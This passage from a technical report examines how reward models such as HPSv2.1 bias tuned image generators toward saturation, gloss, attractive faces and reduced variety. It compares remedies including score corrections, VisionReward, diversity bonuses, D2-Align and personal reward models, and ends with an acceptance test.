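| Tuned model | 0.38 | 0.42 |

Tuning adds 0.08 to saturation at either guidance scale, and raising the scale from 5 to 10 adds 0.04 in either model. The tuned model at a scale of 10 is therefore 0.12 more saturated than the base model at a scale of 5, and a third of that difference comes from guidance. If the tuned model were more saturated than the base model only at the higher scale, the auditor would conclude that tuning had made the generator more sensitive to guidance.

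Next, the auditor repeats the tuning with the same method but a different reward, such as GenEval. Guo and colleagues compared tuned versions of Stable Diffusion in this way. If saturation rises only with HPSv2.1, the reward determines at least the direction of the change. The auditor could then tune on HPSv2.1 at only the early generation steps to see how much the method adds to the increase.

The auditor then makes increasingly saturated copies of some photographs. People rate the images one at a time, with no time limit, and the auditor compares their ratings with scores from HPSv2.1 and CLIP. As with exaggerated faces, the scores may keep rising with saturation after people's ratings peak. If people instead rate the originals highest, a model whose scores rise with saturation has made an error or learned from choices made under different conditions.

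An auditor can use prompts with explicit requests to check whether the model's scores reflect those requests. *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026) includes an example in which HPSv3 scored a colour picture above a black-and-white one, although the prompt specified black and white. A single example could have other explanations, so the auditor would need to compare scores for colour and greyscale copies of many pictures.

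Evidence suggests that tuning on HPSv2.1 can go further than people want. Yuan and colleagues found that raters in HPSv2's data had chosen the more colourful pictures somewhat more often, so the push towards colour may come from human taste. But Shen and colleagues' annotators rated a smaller share of FLUX Dev's pictures excellent after it was tuned with DanceGRPO on HPSv2.1. The share fell from 8.2% to 5.3% for realism and from 9.8% to 8.5% for aesthetics, while the HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.289 to 0.297. The drop for aesthetics is small, but tuning on a reward that had captured people's taste should have raised that rating.

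For gloss, Chen and colleagues show a picture generated from a prompt for minimalism, which people scored low because it looked oily and overworked. HPSv2.1 scored it highly, but the score fell when the researchers added "realistic" to the prompt. The model can apparently distinguish gloss from realism but doesn't penalize gloss when the prompt doesn't mention it.

The last step is to remove the preference and tune the generator again. For saturation, the developer could train two reward models on the same choices, one with the original pictures and one with random changes to their colour, as *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* did for its own model. If pictures from the generator tuned on the second reward model no longer became more saturated, and its other improvements remained, the colour preference would be the cause.

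Shen and colleagues came closest to this test for gloss. They scored each picture twice with HPSv2.1, once with words such as "realistic" added to the prompt and once with words for an unwanted look, and used the difference as the reward. Preferences that affect both scores equally largely cancel out. Annotators rated 38.9% of pictures excellent for realism with this reward, compared with 5.9% for the same basic training method with the ordinary score. The gain suggests that the ordinary score was holding realism back. However, the new reward also favored realism directly, and the subtraction removed other preferences along with any preference for gloss.

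On this evidence, oversaturation after tuning on HPSv2.1 most likely comes from raters' mild liking for colourful pictures, which the reward model and the training method exaggerated, and guidance probably added to it. PickScore's raters showed no overall preference for more colourful pictures, so error in the reward model or the training method is a better explanation there. The evidence that human taste causes glossiness is weaker still, because the people who judged glossy pictures mostly marked them down.

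## Reducing the bias and checking the result

A developer can act to reduce a bias when people rate the outputs, when the reward model scores them, during tuning, or when deciding whose taste the generator should serve. Changing how people rate outputs is the most expensive remedy because it requires collecting new data, but it is the only one that keeps a bias out of the preference data.

### Collecting better ratings

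The first thing to change is the wording of the instructions, since asking about fidelity weakened raters' preference for attractive faces. Mannering and colleagues consider this a more durable finding than their correction to the scores. But the preference didn't disappear, and a question about fidelity doesn't measure what people like. A developer could ask raters separately whether a picture is well made, whether it fits the prompt and whether they like it. A reward model with a score for each would at least show when liking for a picture had outweighed its fit to the prompt.

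The reward model VisionReward takes this much further. Xu and colleagues had annotators answer 61 yes-or-no questions about images, such as whether the details are refined. Each question has a weight, fitted by logistic regression to people's overall choices, and the reward is the sum of the weights for the questions answered "yes". A bias can still enter through the weights, but the developer can see it. If bright lighting had a large weight, for example, the developer could reduce that weight.

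VisionReward can also filter training pairs, keeping only those in which one output scores at least as well as the other on every dimension. In a test on videos, ordinary direct preference optimisation raised the overall score from 4.30 to 4.52 but lowered the score for matching the prompt from 1.73 to 1.70. With the filtered pairs, the scores rose to 4.57 and 1.77. These scores come from VisionReward, so they don't show that people liked the videos more. The filter would also miss a halo effect that raised the scores on every dimension at once, as an attractive face might.

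For VisionReward's image data, specially trained annotators gave about 3 million answers about 48,000 images, or more than 60 per image. Even with this extra detail, VisionReward was nearly as accurate as HPSv2 on HPSv2's own dataset, predicting 81.7% of choices compared with 83.3%.

More varied raters help only if the developer keeps their individual ratings, because nobody can recover individual tastes from an average. In Maerten and colleagues' dataset, each person rated 365 images on average, which is enough to study personal taste as well as agreement between raters.

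Some apparent disagreement is noise. When Maerten and colleagues left out pairs that a person had rated almost equally, their model's accuracy rose to nearly 80%. A developer could therefore treat close ratings as ties and show raters some pairs twice. If someone reverses a choice a week later, it probably isn't worth keeping, but consistent disagreements between people are.

### Correcting the score for attractiveness

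If the reward model already exists, the developer can adjust its scores. Mannering and colleagues' correction for attractive faces is

Ŝ = S + b0·A + b1

where S is the original score, A is a classifier's estimate of attractiveness, and Ŝ is the corrected score. A negative b0 takes more points from more attractive faces. The constant b1 shifts all scores equally, so it doesn't affect which picture wins.

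Suppose b0 is −1 and b1 is 0.6. One portrait scores 10.0 and has an attractiveness of 0.9, while another scores 9.8 and has an attractiveness of 0.2. Their corrected scores are 9.7 and 10.2, so the second portrait now ranks higher.

The researchers chose b0 and b1 to minimise

‖S − Ŝ‖² + λI(A; Ŝ)

The first term penalises changes to the scores, which preserves most of what the reward model has learned. The second contains the mutual information between attractiveness and the corrected score, which measures how much knowing one tells you about the other and is zero if they are independent. The weight λ balances the two terms.

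For each generator, the researchers fitted the correction on 1,000 images and tested it on another 9,000. After correction, the correlations ranged from −0.01 to 0.11 across all five generators and four reward models. In one pairing, the correlation fell from 0.33 to 0.09. The correction needs only two fitted numbers and a classifier.

This correction can remove only a bias toward a trait that someone has thought of and measured. If HPSv3 also gives higher scores to images with golden light, no choice of b0 and b1 will remove that bias, because A is unrelated to the light except where it happens to occur with attractive faces. The developer could add a term for light, but it would need its own classifier.

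Each classifier also makes its own errors. If the attractiveness classifier underrates one ethnic group, the correction gives portraits of that group extra points. If it rates well-lit faces as more attractive, the correction penalises good lighting.

Mannering and colleagues want attractiveness to affect the score only when the user asks for it, but their formula doesn't include the prompt. An attractive portrait would lose points even if the user had requested one, so the developer would have to switch the correction off for such prompts.

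Tuning a generator on the corrected score would be a harder test than rescoring existing images. The researchers had to fit b0 separately for each generator, so the best value may change as tuning changes the generator. The generator could also learn to make faces that people find attractive but the classifier doesn't label as attractive. The developer should refit the correction during tuning and check the result with human raters, or at least a different classifier.

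### Weaker optimisation and mixed rewards

A larger β or an earlier stop limits every bias in the reward, including those nobody has identified, but it also gives up some of the improvement. Early stopping is simpler because the developer can save copies of the model during one tuning run and have people compare them, while finding a good β usually takes several runs.

The usual KL penalty has a particular weakness in image generators. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, found that the first third of the generation steps accounts for about 66% of the change in diversity. The penalty at each step is proportional to

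‖x_tuned − x_base‖² / σ²

where the x terms are the two models' average predictions and σ² is the variance of the noise at that step. The noise is greatest at the start, so the penalty is weakest when the generator is settling the pose and composition. Later it becomes strong enough to hold back improvements in detail. Liu and colleagues instead drop σ² and apply the penalty only to the first four steps, out of the six or ten they use in training.

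Mixing rewards can also help, as adding CLIP to HPSv2.1 did for FLUX. The image model Krea 2 uses four rewards, for aesthetics, following the prompt, rendering text and avoiding structural errors. Lee and colleagues added the structural-error reward because optimising for aesthetics and the prompt alone could produce plausible pictures with extra fingers or malformed limbs. A mixture works best when its rewards have different biases, because two reward models that both favour smiling faces will still favour them when combined.

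### Paying for variety

A developer can also reward variety directly. Liu and colleagues explain the need for this with a simple model of how kinds of image compete during tuning. If kind k has share w_k of the outputs and average reward r_k, its share changes at the rate

dw_k/dt = w_k(r_k − r̄)

where r̄ is the average reward over all outputs. Suppose two kinds start at 50% each and one earns 0.1 more. The odds in its favour grow as e^(0.1t), so after 30 units of training time it makes up 95% of the outputs. With nothing to counter it, even a tiny advantage eventually wins.

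Their remedy sorts the images from one prompt into groups that look alike and gives each image a bonus of

0.7 × √(N/n)

where N is the number of images and n is the number in that image's group. If nine of twelve portraits face the camera and three are in profile, the bonuses are 0.81 and 1.40. A profile then earns more in total unless its quality score is at least 0.59 lower. Reward models use different scales, so a bonus that suits one could overwhelm another.

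Together, the bonus and the early penalty increased the perceptual distance between images from the same prompt by 14–19%, compared with Flow-GRPO without a KL penalty. Scores from PickScore and other reward models also rose slightly. But the tuned generators still differed a lot from the originals. The FID between images from tuned and untuned Stable Diffusion 3.5, which measures how different the two sets are, fell only from 56.2 to 43.1. Liu and colleagues left the KL penalty out of the comparison because it slowed the gains in quality too much, so the result doesn't show that their method beats a well-chosen penalty.

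Lee and colleagues needed a similar bonus for Krea 2's prompt expander, a language model that turns short prompts into detailed ones. Such a model can settle on one safe style when image scores dominate its training, so they rewarded visual differences among the images from each prompt. They kept this reward throughout training because, when they gradually reduced it, variety quickly collapsed once its weight became too small.

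*Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) warns that simply adding a diversity reward can change which generator counts as best and so mislead training. It instead rewards the change in diversity from one generation step to the next. Without discounting, these changes add up to the final diversity minus the starting diversity, so the generator still earns more for a varied result. Changing which generator counts as best also seems unavoidable, because if only quality earns reward, the best generator always produces the highest-scoring picture.

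*Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, describes a more specialised remedy called DisCo, which is meant to give the people in a group picture different faces. Developers of text models can use verbalized sampling, which needs no retraining.

### D2-Align's learned correction

Chen and colleagues designed D2-Align to change which way the reward pushes a generator. Adding words such as "realistic" to a prompt can counter HPSv2.1's bias toward glossy images, but finding those words by hand is slow. D2-Align instead learns a change to the prompt's embedding.

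HPSv2.1's score is the cosine similarity between an image's embedding and the prompt's embedding, e. The method has five steps:

1. Freeze the generator and HPSv2.1, and create an adjustable vector b of the same length as e.
2. Calculate e₊ from e + b and e₋ from e − b, scaling each to length 1.
3. Combine them as e₋ + 1.5(e₊ − e₋). Without the scaling, this would equal e + 2b, so it moves the prompt's embedding in the direction of b.
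4. Score the frozen generator's images against the moved embedding, and adjust b to raise the score. Repeat for 3,000 steps.
5. Freeze b, then tune the generator for 20 steps with the score against the moved embedding as its reward.

Chen and colleagues say that b corrects the reward model's biases. But step 4 looks for a direction in which the untuned generator's pictures score well, and it uses no human judgements about gloss or sameness. The correction may therefore work partly by reducing the reward for moving away from those pictures.

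The table gives results on DivGenBench, along with the HPSv2.1 score and GenEval accuracy. Lower values are better only for face similarity.

| Generator | HPSv2.1 | GenEval | Face similarity | Style coverage | Layout dispersion | Photographic variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX before tuning | 0.310 | 0.663 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.522 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
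| DanceGRPO with b | 0.319 | 0.641 | 0.278 | 0.205 | 0.604 | 0.437 |
| D2-Align | 0.343 | 0.636 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

D2-Align raised the HPSv2.1 score and improved all four measures of variety, but GenEval accuracy fell slightly. When 20 human evaluators compared five generators on 100 prompts, they chose D2-Align's picture as the best overall 48.2% of the time.

DanceGRPO tuned the generator for 300 steps and D2-Align for 20, so the shorter run could explain some of the difference. The third row is a fairer test because it adds b to DanceGRPO and changes nothing else. Variety recovered fully, but the gain in HPSv2.1 score shrank from 0.051 to 0.009. Stopping ordinary DanceGRPO early might have had a similar effect.

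Another comparison is more favourable to D2-Align. Flow-GRPO, tuned on HPSv2.1 and CLIP together, reached the same HPSv2.1 score as D2-Align, 0.343, but its style coverage was 0.133, about half of D2-Align's. A smaller gain in the score therefore probably doesn't fully explain D2-Align's greater variety. Plotting variety against the HPSv2.1 score throughout each run would show how much the correction adds.

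The method also needs a reward model that compares a prompt embedding with an image embedding. HPSv3 uses a different kind of network, so a developer couldn't apply the formula to it directly.

### A reward model for each person

A single score can't reflect the tastes of people who want opposite things, so Maerten and colleagues' reward model predicts each person's taste separately. For a new user, it needs about 15 rated images. It uses these ratings to find the five most similar people in its training data, then blends what it has learned about them.

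When two people prefer different pictures in a pair, a shared score can agree with only one of them, so it can be right at most 50% of the time on average. The personal model was right 61.4% of the time for people in its training data, but only 55.2% for new users.

The researchers then used the model to improve prompts. In each of up to five rounds, a language model proposed 20 versions of a prompt, an image generator drew them, and the highest-scoring version became the starting point for the next. In a blind study with 7,650 comparisons, people chose between these pictures, unoptimised ones, and pictures optimised with HPSv3 or with Q-Align, another shared reward model.

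| Picture | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Optimised for the person judging | 1065 |
| Optimised for someone else | 1038 |
| Unoptimised | 1016 |
| Optimised with HPSv3 | 959 |
| Optimised with Q-Align | 922 |

A picture optimised for the person judging it should beat an unoptimised one about 57% of the time and beat one optimised for someone else about 54% of the time. Nearly half of the 49-point gain over the unoptimised picture also appeared when the picture was optimised for someone else, so that part wasn't personal and could come from better training data or a general liking for realism. The study covered only six target users and 18 prompts, and all six users were in the training data.

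*Personalize at Test Time* (2026) describes a method that uses only a limited number of a user's choices to learn how much weight to give each of several existing reward models for that user. The personal mixture represented people's preferences better than any single reward model did, but it can't learn a taste for something that none of those models measures.

Developers could also tailor the reward to a group. Maerten and colleagues did this for age groups by averaging what their model had learned about the people in each one. People of the same age can still have different tastes, so grouping people by the pictures they like might work better.

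### Variety for everyone or for each user

The earlier example of a divided public shows how personal reward models would affect variety. Half of the raters like a trait best at −1, and the other half like it best at 2. With a β of 0.05, a shared reward gives everyone outputs with a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 0.2.

With separate rewards, the first group gets a mean of −0.8 and the second a mean of 1.6. The variance across all outputs rises to 1.64, more than the base model's 1, but each user still sees a variance of only 0.2. Personalisation restores variety across the population and gives each person outputs closer to what they like, but it doesn't widen the range each person sees.

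Maerten and colleagues' repeated runs suggest that this narrowing happens in practice. They optimised the same prompt twice for each of three users, with different random suggestions from the language model. Both runs for one user produced a weathered concrete wall in a mystical forest, and both runs for another produced warm golden light. The researchers reasonably take this as evidence that the model has found a stable taste, but the user may still tire of golden light after seeing it in many pictures.

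A user who sees only pictures in golden light can't show that they like anything else. A developer could choose one of every four candidate pictures from outside the user's predicted taste, or add a diversity bonus to the personal reward.

### Krea's declared taste

To avoid averaging tastes, Krea tuned FLUX.1 Krea in 2025 towards a particular look that its team liked. *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* summarises the approach as covering as many styles as possible in pre-training, then deliberately collapsing towards a target aesthetic.

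In the divided-public example, choosing the second group's taste would give everyone outputs with a mean of 1.6 and a variance of 0.2. That mean is 0.4 from the second group's favourite, compared with 1.6 under the shared reward. For the first group, the distance grows from 1.4 to 2.6. A declared taste can therefore please some people much more than an average does, but everyone still gets similar outputs, centred on a different point.

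It could still increase variety across models if several companies chose different tastes and users knew which one suited them. That benefit would disappear if every company copied the most successful look. Black Forest Labs, which released the model with Krea, describes its images as diverse, but the only evidence in the announcement is preference results, not measurements of variety.

Krea has since moved away from a single look. Lee and colleagues designed Krea 2 to cover many styles and let users steer it with reference images, mixing and strengthening their styles. The team used aesthetic scores only to discard extremely poor pictures, not to make high-scoring ones more common in training. This leaves more of the choice to users, which seems the better remedy for people who know what they want, but those who type a few words and take the first picture will still get the default look.

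### An acceptance test

Before accepting any of these remedies, the developer should retune the generator and test its outputs. The developer should set the pass marks before the test, because someone who has seen the results can usually find some measure that improved.

1. Start two copies of the same base model. Tune one on the old reward and the other on the corrected reward, with the same method and settings, and save versions of both along the way.
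2. Repeat the matched-pair tests on the corrected reward. Include traits related to the corrected one, such as youth and smooth skin if the correction was for attractiveness.
3. Measure variety within and across prompts, comparing versions that new raters judge to be equally good. The old and corrected scores may be on different scales, so equal scores don't mean equal quality.
4. Ask for things the old reward discouraged, including ugly faces, sad or angry people, grainy photographs and unusual styles. Include opposite requests as well, since a generator that can no longer draw an attractive face has only acquired a new bias.
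5. Have new raters compare both tuned generators with the base model without knowing which is which. Ask separately about fidelity, fit to the prompt and liking.

The results for an attractiveness correction might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Measure | Base model | Old reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractiveness when the prompt asks for an unattractive face | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
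| Attractiveness when the prompt asks for an attractive face | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Share of faces that look under 25 | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Effective number of different faces among 16 | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| Raters' liking, as a win rate against the base model | – | 60% | 59% |

The correction has let the generator follow requests about attractiveness again, with almost no loss in liking. But the faces are as young as before and hardly more varied. The developer should accept the correction for attractiveness and keep working on age and variety, perhaps with a second correction and a diversity bonus.

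The comparison has to include the base model. In Maerten and colleagues' study, the pictures optimised with HPSv3 ranked above those optimised with Q-Align, but both ranked below the unoptimised pictures. Comparing only the optimised pictures would not have shown that both methods had made them worse.

It takes about 780 independent comparisons to detect a true win rate of 55% with 80% reliability, and more if each rater supplies many of them. A test of that size could not distinguish the 60% and 59% in the example.

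Raters should also describe, in their own words, how pictures from the two tuned generators differ. If many mention that the new faces all look to the left, the developer has found a bias that no classifier was set up to detect.
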